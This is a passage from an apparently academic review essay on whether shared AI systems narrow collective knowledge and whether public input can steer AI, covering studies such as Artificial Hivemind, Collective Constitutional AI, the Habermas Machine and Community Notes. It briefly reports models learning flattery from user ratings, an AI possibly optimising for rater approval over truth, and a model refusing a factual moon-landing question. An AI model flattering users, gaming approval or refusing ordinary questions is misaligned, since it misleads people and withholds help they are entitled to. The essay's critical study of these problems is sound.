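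This gives some support to the view that better members make a better group, though the effect may not carry over to another language. The test is rough because a few lines of instruction are a weak substitute for alignment through training. A single researcher also designed the index and ran the studies. More broadly, Lee and colleagues observe that large simulations of agent societies tend to give agents few goals of their own, while the economic experiments that give them separate goals are mostly small. Nobody has yet tested thousands of well-aligned agents working for people who want different things.

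The evidence moderately favours the institutional view on whether well-behaved AI systems are enough. The same model produced good or bad group results depending on who coordinated the work, what each agent could see and how many sellers there were. Better individual alignment would probably still help, particularly with invented claims and careless conformity. People who rely on ordinary politics can also reply that competition law is part of ordinary politics. The petrol stations are a difficulty for the gradual disempowerment hypothesis too, because their margins rose even though they depended on drivers' money as much as ever.

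## Whether shared AI systems narrow what a society explores and knows

German drivers paid more because pricing programs reacted to each other. People can also end up worse off together when their AI systems never interact, because everyone consults the same one. Suppose a hundred novelists ask the same model for a plot. Each gets a better plot than she would have thought of in the same time, but publishers receive a hundred similar novels. No novelist can fix this by refusing the model's help, since her book would get worse and the other ninety-nine would still be alike. The three people who replaced their separate guesses with one model's answer had the same problem.

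The sources of shared knowledge can shrink too. A programmer who fixes a bug with a chatbot has little reason to post the question on a public forum. The next programmer with that bug can't find the answer there, and AI developers can't train future models on it. If this is happening widely, it is a clear case of drift, because every step makes sense to the person who takes it.

### Stories and metaphors

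In an early experiment on creative writing, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI assistance improved what individuals wrote but made their work more alike. Li and colleagues point out that the experiment studied people and AI in isolation, so it can't show what happens when writers also read and borrow from each other.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found reason to doubt that giving each writer a different model would solve the problem. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a motto, and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They then turned every answer into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how similar the lists were. A score near 1 means that two answers have nearly the same meaning.

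Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Within a single model, the average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise phone cases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two advertisements for phone cases will look similar by this measure. For a fairer comparison, they scored pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

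The original study also lacks a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, and 80.5% compared it to a river. But plenty of people would say "river" too, and time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Without human answers to the same requests, nobody can tell how much variety people lose by asking a model.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more varied. This would be an easy remedy if people used it, but someone who needs one good metaphor has no particular reason to ask for an unusual one. Jiang and colleagues argue that such methods leave too much of the work to users.

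Contact with AI doesn't always make people's ideas less varied. In the word-guessing game that mixed groups won, people tried more different words when some of the other players were AI than when all were human. The mixed groups' guesses were still less varied overall than those of the all-human groups. Li and colleagues also describe a 2025 creative writing experiment by Shiiku and others with networks of people and AI systems. The AI systems started out better than the people, but their work became less varied over time. The mixed networks started lower and gradually improved. Perhaps people lose variety mainly when they adopt a model's suggestion, and less when they treat it as one more idea to respond to.

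### Scientists who use AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified about 311,000 of them as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

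To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues placed each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured the distance across the region that each sample of papers covered. This distance was 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to engage with each other than papers that cited the same non-AI study, a pattern the researchers call "lonely crowds".

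They found that AI research clustered where data were plentiful, while a topic's popularity and its priority for funders made almost no difference. A young scientist who wants to use AI will do better with a well-stocked protein database than with a question about the origins of some natural phenomenon, for which data are scarce.

Hao and colleagues state in their abstract that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied, a stronger claim than their measurement supports. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they could be tightly clustered while science as a whole covered as many topics as before. Science would narrow only if AI papers displaced other work. Papers that share a method may also seem closer in topic than they are because they share its vocabulary. Most of the period studied came before chatbots, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause.

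Research on whole fields is more reassuring. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that the variety of topics in physics and mathematics has hardly changed since 2022. Variety fell in computer science, but the paper attributes this to computer scientists' enthusiasm for deep learning and generative AI. It also finds that much of the similarity between papers comes from their format, which adds to the doubt about vocabulary.

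Individual AI papers can be unusually inventive. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) examined over a million publications and scored their creativity by combining novelty with citations. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. Papers that used existing AI tools were better at combining old ideas in new ways than at introducing new concepts. Part of the advantage may come from including citations in the score, because AI papers tend to attract citations regardless of how creative they are.

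These results are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues, because a thousand papers could each join two ideas for the first time and still draw on the same few databases. Ding and colleagues also cite evidence that AI-assisted research proposals to the US National Institutes of Health were more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research. If this finding holds up, funding gives scientists an incentive to do more similar work.

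### Questions that nobody posts

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer each other's questions, and AI developers have used it heavily as training data. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and others estimated that its activity fell 25% compared with other websites after ChatGPT's release, and another study put the fall at 14%. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined which questions people had stopped asking. They analysed more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and had an AI model grade a sample of those about the programming language Python.

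Basic questions fell from 33% of all questions before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Basic questions disappeared mostly from subjects that already had a large archive for chatbots to learn from. These are shares, so they don't show that the number of advanced questions rose. If the total had fallen by three-quarters, programmers would be posting slightly fewer advanced questions than before.

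Losing beginners could matter more than losing easy questions, which have already been answered many times. Some of those beginners would have been answering hard questions in ten years. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research that attributes the decline mainly to newer users, while experienced contributors stay active. Hao and colleagues found something similar in science, where teams that used AI had 31% fewer junior members.

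Other public sources have held up better. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 90 hobby communities on Reddit with 26 that give factual advice on subjects such as law and personal finance. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. Detection software found too little AI-written text to hide even the smallest decline that earlier studies had reported for Reddit.

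Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They often found differences as large as those other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT, because some communities had been growing faster than others for years. This gives good reason to distrust the exact figures for Stack Overflow, but a test on Reddit can't show that Stack Overflow's losses had another cause.

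The evidence on Wikipedia is thinner. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lyu and others as showing that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects ChatGPT handles well. Ibrahim and Zaki describe the same study's effects on contributions as "bounded". Neither description supports a claim that Wikipedia is collapsing.

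Knowledge that disappears from a public website may survive elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, suggest that people may still be working through the same problems in private chats and company wikis. In that case society hasn't lost the knowledge, but most people can no longer look it up.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues built a mathematical model of what might happen if people stopped contributing. It divides knowledge into two kinds. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Specific knowledge concerns a single case, such as one patient's symptoms, and is worthless without general knowledge to interpret it.

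A doctor who works hard on a difficult case learns about her patient and, as a by-product, adds a little to medical knowledge. Only what she learns about the patient benefits her, so that determines how hard she works. When an AI system assesses the patient and gives her that information directly, she makes less effort and no longer adds to medical knowledge.

The stock of general knowledge changes from one generation to the next as follows:

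*next stock = 1 ÷ [D + 1 ÷ (stock + contributions)]*

D is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. Contributions grow with each person's effort and with the number of people who pool what they learn. If D is 0.1, a knowledge stock of 5 with contributions of 5 stays at 5. If AI halves the contributions, the next generation inherits about 4.3. Since specific knowledge is worth less when there is less general knowledge, that generation has less reason to put in effort, and contributions fall again.

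Whether this ends in collapse depends largely on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. When the stock is low, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to the square of the stock, while the effort people choose is proportional to the stock raised to the power ε/2. If a low stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. If ε is 2, people's effort only halves, so a small enough stock will recover. If ε is 6, their effort falls to an eighth, and the stock shrinks to zero.

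When ε is above 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, while one that starts with enough can stay at a high level. But once the accuracy of AI advice passes a certain threshold, the high level can no longer be sustained, and every society loses all its general knowledge. When ε is below 4, this total loss doesn't occur, although better AI advice still reduces general knowledge. In both cases, more accurate AI benefits people up to a point and then harms them.

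An elasticity of 4 is high. It means a 10% cut in the reward for effort would reduce people's effort by about a third. Kallel and El Louadi note that nobody has measured the real figure, and it probably varies between fields. Doctors must train for years whether or not an AI system could help them, which limits how far their effort can fall. The threshold also depends on how effort turns into general knowledge. If contributions grew with the square of effort, the threshold would be 2.

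The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is already false in some fields. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted protein structures that nobody had worked out in a laboratory. Acemoglu and colleagues mention programs that found new ways to multiply matrices, and they accept that AI can make discoveries wherever a computer can check the results, as in formal proofs. When they add such discoveries to the model, knowledge no longer falls to zero, but better AI advice still reduces people's share of the work and lowers total knowledge. If AI's discoveries increased quickly enough, they could outweigh that loss. The model's warning is therefore more relevant to fields such as child-rearing or local politics, where results are slow and hard to check, than to mathematics.

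### When the shared answer is better

Less variety isn't always a loss. In the word game, people who played alone varied their guesses the most (86% of the guesses in a game were different words), but they scored lower than human groups whose members passed on their best guess. Patients are better off when every doctor in a hospital prescribes the right dose than when the doses vary. Hao and colleagues also accept that when many scientists work on one problem, they may check each other's results and reach a practical solution sooner.

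Variety is worth more when nobody yet knows the best answer, or when the best answer may change. Suppose every doctor prescribes the antibiotic that an AI system ranks first. Patients may do better this year, but nobody finds out whether the second choice would have worked as well, and bacteria everywhere are exposed to the same drug. A related model, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues), supports keeping AI systems somewhat separate. In the model, replacing systems that learn from local or specialised data with a single system for everyone makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject.

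A society can probably keep exploring even if most people use the shared answer, as long as some have the means and the motive to look elsewhere. Hong, Page and Riolo's simulated forecasters had that motive because they earned more for being right when others were wrong. A research funder could do something similar by reserving money for questions with little data.

### What might keep variety alive

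Acemoglu and colleagues consider the more drastic remedy of deliberately making AI advice less accurate. If general knowledge had already fallen too far, a government would first suspend the advice until people had rebuilt it, and then permanently cap the advice's accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi think this is politically infeasible, and it is hard to imagine a health minister defending worse medical advice today for the sake of medical knowledge decades from now.

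They prefer better ways to pool what people learn, which always helps in the model. But pooling has steeply diminishing returns. In very large communities, the AI accuracy that society can tolerate rises only with the logarithm of the number of people who share their findings. Going from a million people to a billion helps only as much as going from a thousand to a million. Better archives could delay a collapse but might not keep pace with rapidly improving AI.

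In 2024, Jason Burton and 27 other scientists proposed less costly measures in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to the Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, they want developers to disclose the sources of their training data and accept external audits and monitoring. They also think language models can help collective intelligence by translating for people who would otherwise be left out of a discussion, or by summarising opposing views. But they warn that models could make people less motivated to contribute to Wikipedia and Stack Overflow.

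The fall in activity on Stack Overflow fits that warning, but the later studies of writing, science and public forums don't test the recommendations. Audits could show that models' answers were converging, but they wouldn't give anyone a reason to post a solution or try an unfashionable idea. Disclosure would be useful in Törnberg's proposed institutions, because an editor who picks reviewers from different model families needs to know whether those models learned from the same text.

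The losses measured so far concern how well groups explore more than how well people live. No study has shown that clustered research topics prevented anyone from getting a cure, or that programmers write worse software because beginners stopped posting. Shared AI systems may more directly threaten people's say over their future. Burton and colleagues worry that language models underrepresent minority views, creating a false impression of agreement. People who wrongly believe that nobody shares their objection are less likely to raise it, which makes a bad decision harder to reverse.

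This evidence gives weak support to the gradual disempowerment view. AI can make a group's work more alike even as each member benefits, and making models serve their users more faithfully wouldn't prevent that. But studies of whole scientific fields have found little narrowing that they could attribute to AI, and the predicted collapse depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. People who expect institutions to solve the problem also have an unusually easy case here, because a funder or journal can start rewarding neglected questions without waiting for its rivals to agree.

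## Whether the public's interests can be gathered and used to steer AI

To steer AI toward human interests in general, someone has to find out what people want, whereas a research funder can reward neglected questions without knowing what everybody wants from science. There may be no single answer. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) calls the idea of a universally moral AI ill-defined because human morality varies between people, situations and periods of history.

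People who disagree can still make decisions together, as towns do when they pass budgets. The harder problem is that a group may have no clear and consistent view even when each of its members does.

### Votes that go in circles

Suppose three people have to decide how a chatbot should answer contested political questions. It could give both sides, decline to answer or take a side. Ben, one of the three, would like it to decline, but he thinks false balance is worse than an open opinion.

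| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Give both sides | Decline | Take a side |
| Ben | Decline | Take a side | Give both sides |
| Cara | Take a side | Give both sides | Decline |

Ana and Cara prefer giving both sides to declining. Ana and Ben prefer declining to taking a side. Ben and Cara prefer taking a side to giving both sides. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Condorcet noticed this problem in 1785.

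A chair could settle the matter by holding two votes in a row, but could then pick the result by choosing the order of the votes. If the first vote is between declining and taking a side, declining wins and then loses to giving both sides, which is what Ana wants. If the first vote is between taking a side and giving both, taking a side wins and then loses to declining, which is what Ben wants.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that better voting rules can't remove the problem completely. Arrow considered rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

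- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how its members order those two, whatever they think of a third.
- No member's preferences always prevail over everyone else's.

This rules out a perfect formula for deriving a society's priorities from its members' rankings. It doesn't show that people have no interests in common, or that majority preferences form a cycle in every group. If Ben disliked false balance less and ranked taking a side last, giving both sides would beat each of the other options. In general, majority voting works well when the options lie along a line and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite.

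Many elections instead drop the second condition, so a losing candidate can affect who wins. A rule can also take into account how strongly people feel, but this requires comparing one person's strength of feeling with another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate. Or a group can stop trying to rank every option and look only for those that nearly all its members accept. The main attempts to steer AI by public opinion mostly do this, and they help little when people disagree.

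### Asking the public to write the rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that works on public input into technology, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. They built on a method called Constitutional AI. In this method, a model judges possible answers against a list of principles, called a constitution, and training then makes the preferred answers more likely. Developers normally write the constitution themselves.

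In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 adults used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The sample matched the American population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never read or talked about generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275.

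To choose among these, the researchers first used a program to group participants who tended to vote alike, which produced two groups. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the statement scores 0.72. If 99% of one and 50% of the other agree, it scores about 0.5. If the first group made up four-fifths of the participants, the two statements would have almost equal support overall, but the first statement would still score higher because most people in both groups agree with it.

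The cut-off was 0.723, so even the first of these statements would have narrowly missed it. The researchers chose that value because it left 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They reworded the statements that met the cut-off as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", then trained one model on them and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's principles.

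The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on helping people with disabilities. The models did equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including age, religion and disability. It also explained why the evidence shows that the moon landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

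However, the public's model scored two to three points lower for every political group on a test of how closely a model's answers match Americans' political opinions. Huang and colleagues think this is because it refused to give an opinion more often. People had asked for an impartial chatbot, and an impartial chatbot doesn't answer political questions the way they would. So a developer can't find out what the public wants from AI just by measuring how closely a model's opinions match the public's.

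Participants also agreed more than the objection from moral diversity would suggest. Huang and colleagues calculated how divided people were on each statement:

*polarisation = 1 − |share agreeing − share disagreeing|*

The median was 0.25, the value that a split of 87.5% to 12.5% would give. But nearly everyone favours principles such as respect and honesty until two of them conflict, and short statements seldom show what people would give up for them.

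*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to majority rule, because the winning principles govern the model even when it serves people who voted against them. Multiplying the groups' support gives some protection to a minority large enough to form its own group, but none to people scattered across both groups or to the rest of the world, which had no vote.

The researchers also made many choices on the public's behalf. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting and removed proposals that training couldn't carry out, such as a rule that AI should report illegal activity. Anthropic remained free to ignore the results. It later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and otherwise kept its own principles.

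### What OpenAI did with the answers

OpenAI began funding similar experiments in 2023, choosing ten teams from almost 1,000 applicants, according to OpenAI Forum's *Collective Alignment*. Two years later it compared public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and a third lived in the United States.

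The participants never saw the Model Spec. They read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to its interpretation of the Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Spec reflects the participants' views, because the model had already been trained on human preference data and could have relied on it where the Spec was vague.

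Most of the disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To turn these into proposed amendments, OpenAI had a researcher read the participants' explanations and draft changes. Separately, a model drafted changes, tested them, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The model could handle more data but missed some subtleties, such as how people wanted a chatbot to respond to indirect hints of suicide. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

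OpenAI's staff then decided what to adopt, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the main results. The company clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician. Participants also favoured letting models tailor political content more closely, but OpenAI refused because this could target individuals on a huge scale. It postponed a popular proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research.

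OpenAI had a good reason to overrule the public on tailored political content. A voter who asks for a leaflet written for people like her may get something useful, and she has no reason to rank that answer low. The harm arises only when campaigns send a different leaflet to each of fifty million voters, so that nobody can compare what they were told. Adding up people's judgements of single answers will miss this kind of harm. But a company could use the same argument to reject any result it dislikes, by citing risks that only it can see.

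OpenAI's researchers have since tried to record people's reasons as well as their choices. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts, and participants wrote many of the criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary, while another was to include the Islamic context. The full collection keeps such conflicts. A shorter version has up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views.

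The researchers tested the criteria on 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. When the criteria scored one answer above another, individuals agreed a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons. A method can therefore predict what a crowd wants fairly well but predict what any one member wants poorly. This is a reason to let people adjust a chatbot for themselves when their choices affect nobody else.

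*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises such projects in general because people provide input but have no power over how developers finally configure their models. This criticism is fair for both companies' exercises. By OpenAI's own account, public proposals to change higher-level rules are less likely to succeed.

### A machine that drafts common ground

Surveys record the views people already have. Deliberation lets people hear reasons and change their minds, but only a few can take part in a good discussion. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a conflict between including everyone, treating them equally and having them think carefully. A referendum includes everyone and treats them equally but doesn't ensure careful thought, while a small citizens' assembly provides equality and careful thought but leaves most people out.

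Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to ease this conflict. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They usually worked in groups of five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round took about 15 minutes.

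Each participant first writes a short opinion in private. One language model drafts many statements that the group might accept. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings. Participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The models use the criticisms to produce new drafts, and the group votes again.

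The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs, as in the example of the three voters. When the majorities go in a circle, it gives the least weight to the narrowest of them. The method avoids Arrow's result by dropping the second condition. It also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting their supporters' votes, which is useful when one model has written all the drafts. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis by the same team, attributes the statements' popularity more to this election than to any other part of the system.

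To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

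Criticism improved the statements. Between 64% and 68% of participants preferred the revised version to the first one. In a further experiment, the researchers compared machine revisions made with and without the criticisms, and groups ranked those made with the criticisms higher. People are therefore unlikely to have preferred the revised version merely because it came last.

The groups also ended up less divided, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. The statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers after the first round, but gave minority views more than proportional weight after the criticisms. Some people would see this as bias and others as consideration for the minority, but changing how the system counts votes could change it.

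The researchers repeated the exercise as an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of British residents and got similar results. Different groups tended to move in the same direction on contested issues, and the researchers found no sign that bias in the AI had caused this. This matters because a slight bias that would do little harm in one discussion would do a great deal if a whole country used the same mediator.

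Some critics object to the machine's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation organised around consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may undermine people's freedom to reason together. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the process a very controlled form of deliberation, since participants never speak to each other. They can't ask another participant what she meant, or find out that they like her despite her views.

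How serious this is depends on what people need from the process. A committee with a deadline for a joint statement may welcome a good draft. For residents of a divided town who need to go on living together, the conversation could be worth more than the statement. Practitioners who run citizens' assemblies take a middle position. DemNext's *From Projects to Permanence* opposes replacing human facilitators with AI but reports that some digital tools helped.

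The experiments also had no effect on policy, so participants who agreed to raise taxes, for example, would not have to pay more and had little reason to bluff. If a real law depended on the result, an organised group could submit a hundred similar opinions, or withhold its approval to win concessions. Tessler and colleagues accept that the method needs representative participants who act in good faith.

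The machine also hasn't removed the limit on how many people can take part. It can read thousands of opinions, but people still have to write them, read the drafts and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining constraint and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would let far more people be represented, but it would lose much of what made the machine useful. If only a person's representative hears a good argument, she has no more reason than before to accept the result.

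Public discussion can steer AI only if someone acts on the results. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects AI to make structured dialogue possible among tens of thousands of people but warns that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern it.

### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, automatically puts ordinary people's judgements into effect. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The system began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter, and other companies have since copied the idea.

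The scoring program predicts the rating that a particular user will give a particular note:

*rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> · f<sub>n</sub>*

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i<sub>u</sub> is how generously the user tends to rate, f<sub>u</sub> is the user's position on the main line of disagreement, and f<sub>n</sub> is the note's slant along the same line. The product of f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub> is positive when the user and note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note's score is i<sub>n</sub>, the approval that the other terms don't account for.

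The program estimates all these quantities together by finding the values that best predict past ratings, without any labels for who belongs to which camp. It also penalises large values, and penalises a large i<sub>n</sub> more heavily than a large slant, so it attributes a note's popularity to partisanship where possible.

Suppose μ is 0.5, every user is equally generous (i<sub>u</sub> = 0), and the raters fall into two camps, with 80% at +1 and 20% at −1. If we ignore the penalties, two notes with the same average rating get very different scores.

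| | Rating from camp +1 | Rating from camp −1 | Average rating | Slant (f<sub>n</sub>) | Score (i<sub>n</sub>) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note both camps like | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |

For the partisan note, 0.5 + 0.5 gives the first camp's rating of 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 gives the second camp's rating of 0, so the note's score is 0. A larger camp can't get its note shown by numbers alone. X normally requires a score of about 0.4, so even the second note would stay hidden. With these figures, both camps would have to rate a note 0.9 or above for it to be shown.

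This test is so demanding that most notes never appear. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas studied about 1.7 million notes written up to March 2025 and found that more than 90% never reached readers. Those that did took an average of 14 days to appear in 2025, down from over 100 in 2022. Most posts spread mainly in their first hours. Researchers led by Isaac Slaughter estimated in 2025 that a note cuts reposts of a misleading post by about 46% after it appears, but cuts total reposts by only about 12%, because so many happen before then.

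Agreement between camps also doesn't guarantee that a note is true, since both sides can share a mistake. And if one side rejects a well-established fact, the correction may never appear. Without agreement, the post stays up uncorrected, which favors the person who posted it.

In July 2025, X began a pilot that lets AI systems write Community Notes. The AI systems could speed up drafting and cover posts that no volunteer had time to check, while people's ratings still determine which notes appear. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes also using those ratings to train the AI writers. The public would then steer an AI system directly, through a score that favours agreement between opponents over the wishes of the larger side.

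Having AI write notes for people to rate is attractive for a narrow task like adding context to a post. But too many machine-written notes could use up the raters' limited time. An AI trained to win raters' approval may also learn what sounds fair to both camps without learning what is true, and few raters will check every source.

### Values behind the preferences

All these methods start from what people choose, say or approve of. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) think that this is not enough to go on. They want to align both AI systems and the institutions around them with people's values at the same time, because a perfectly obedient system still does harm when it serves an organisation with bad goals. Their co-authors include Tessler and Duvenaud, and Duvenaud also co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment.

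Their main example is a person who joins a social network because she wants real connection. The recommendation program records this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see it as quarterly revenue. Each level responds to a cruder version of what she wanted, and everyone ends up working to keep her scrolling.

Edelman and colleagues argue that preferences can't correct this because they leave out people's reasons. Someone may choose work over family out of ambition or under pressure, and the choice looks the same. Two groups that disagree about free speech may each have arguments that could persuade the other, but a ranking of their preferences makes the dispute look like a difference of taste.

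Written principles do contain reasons, but Edelman and colleagues object that developers leave the model to interpret them. For example, a rule against slurs might lead an AI moderator to ban members of a minority who use a slur among themselves to make it less hurtful. Slogans can also be mistaken for values.

One proposal, "thick models of value", would give values a definite structure, much as grammar structures sentences without determining what people say. Such a model would separate lasting values from fads and addictions, represent shared norms, and record why people hold a value so that an AI system could apply it to new cases. For example, an assistant might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy and doesn't much care about living as long as possible.

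The diagnosis is good, but Edelman and colleagues describe the remedy as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. They also say that it imposes no single vision of a good life. This is harder to accept, because any model that classes one desire as a value and another as an addiction depends on a view of how people should live. They would settle such cases partly by what a person would endorse on reflection, but an AI system that guides the reflection could influence the answer.

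Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, distrust preferences for a different reason. They think that even sincere and coherent values often lead societies into poverty, corruption or collapse. They therefore argue that AI should have a fixed minimum standard that no vote can lower. AI would aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. People could still have AI systems that reflect their different values, as long as those systems meet the minimum standard.

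They argue that the minimum standard matches what people hope for from AI, even though it conflicts with how people behave. People say they want the truth, but they reward flattery when they rate chatbots, and models trained on those ratings learn to agree with them. A system that met the standard would write a persuasive sales pitch if asked, but it wouldn't invent a satisfied customer. It also wouldn't tell a patient a comforting lie, even if the lie made her more likely to take her medicine.

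The case for honesty is strong, and members of the public in Huang and colleagues' study also asked for accurate and impartial answers. Lawfulness is more difficult. Kazeev and Phan use the term mainly to mean that AI shouldn't help people cheat, bribe or escape fair enforcement, and they recognise that some laws are unjust. If a government requires models to repeat an official falsehood, they think a developer must either obey or leave the country. Either way, the people who live there don't get the system they were supposed to have.

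The four minimum standards also apply to one system at a time. The pricing programs at German petrol stations could each have met all four, and drivers would still have paid more. Edelman and colleagues' proposal covers this case better because it includes the market as well as the programs in it.

### Who has the last word

The two proposals disagree about procedure. Kazeev and Phan worry that letting people with bad values negotiate the rules will make those values look legitimate. But someone has to decide which values are too bad to include, and a small group of researchers or executives has no obvious right to do it. Appealing to people's aspirations doesn't avoid this difficulty, because aspirations also conflict. Even if Ana, Ben and Cara each reflected for a year, their majority preferences could still form a cycle.

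LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, concludes that alignment is a governance problem. A system can have a well-specified goal and be easy to inspect, yet still serve one group and harm another. LaCroix would therefore ask whether the system is aligned enough, for whom, and what has to be given up, and wants institutions through which the people affected can challenge the answer. If human interests include a continuing say in how AI is steered, the right to challenge is itself one of those interests, and a better theory of value could not replace it.

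The evidence that public opinion can be gathered is moderately encouraging for those who trust institutions. A thousand strangers agreed on most of the principles they voted on, small groups accepted joint statements on divisive questions, and a simple formula can find notes that political opponents both respect. There is much less evidence that these methods already steer AI. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the public but kept the final decision, so proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument can reply that a company listens only while it needs the public's goodwill. People who rely on ordinary politics can add that an elected legislature, unlike a survey, can make a company comply.

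A developer could give up some of its discretion by promising in advance to adopt any principle that passed a published threshold, and by letting an outside body judge its reasons for refusing the rest. OpenAI would then have had to defend its decision on tailored political content to that body, which might well have accepted it.

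## Whether designed rules keep groups on course

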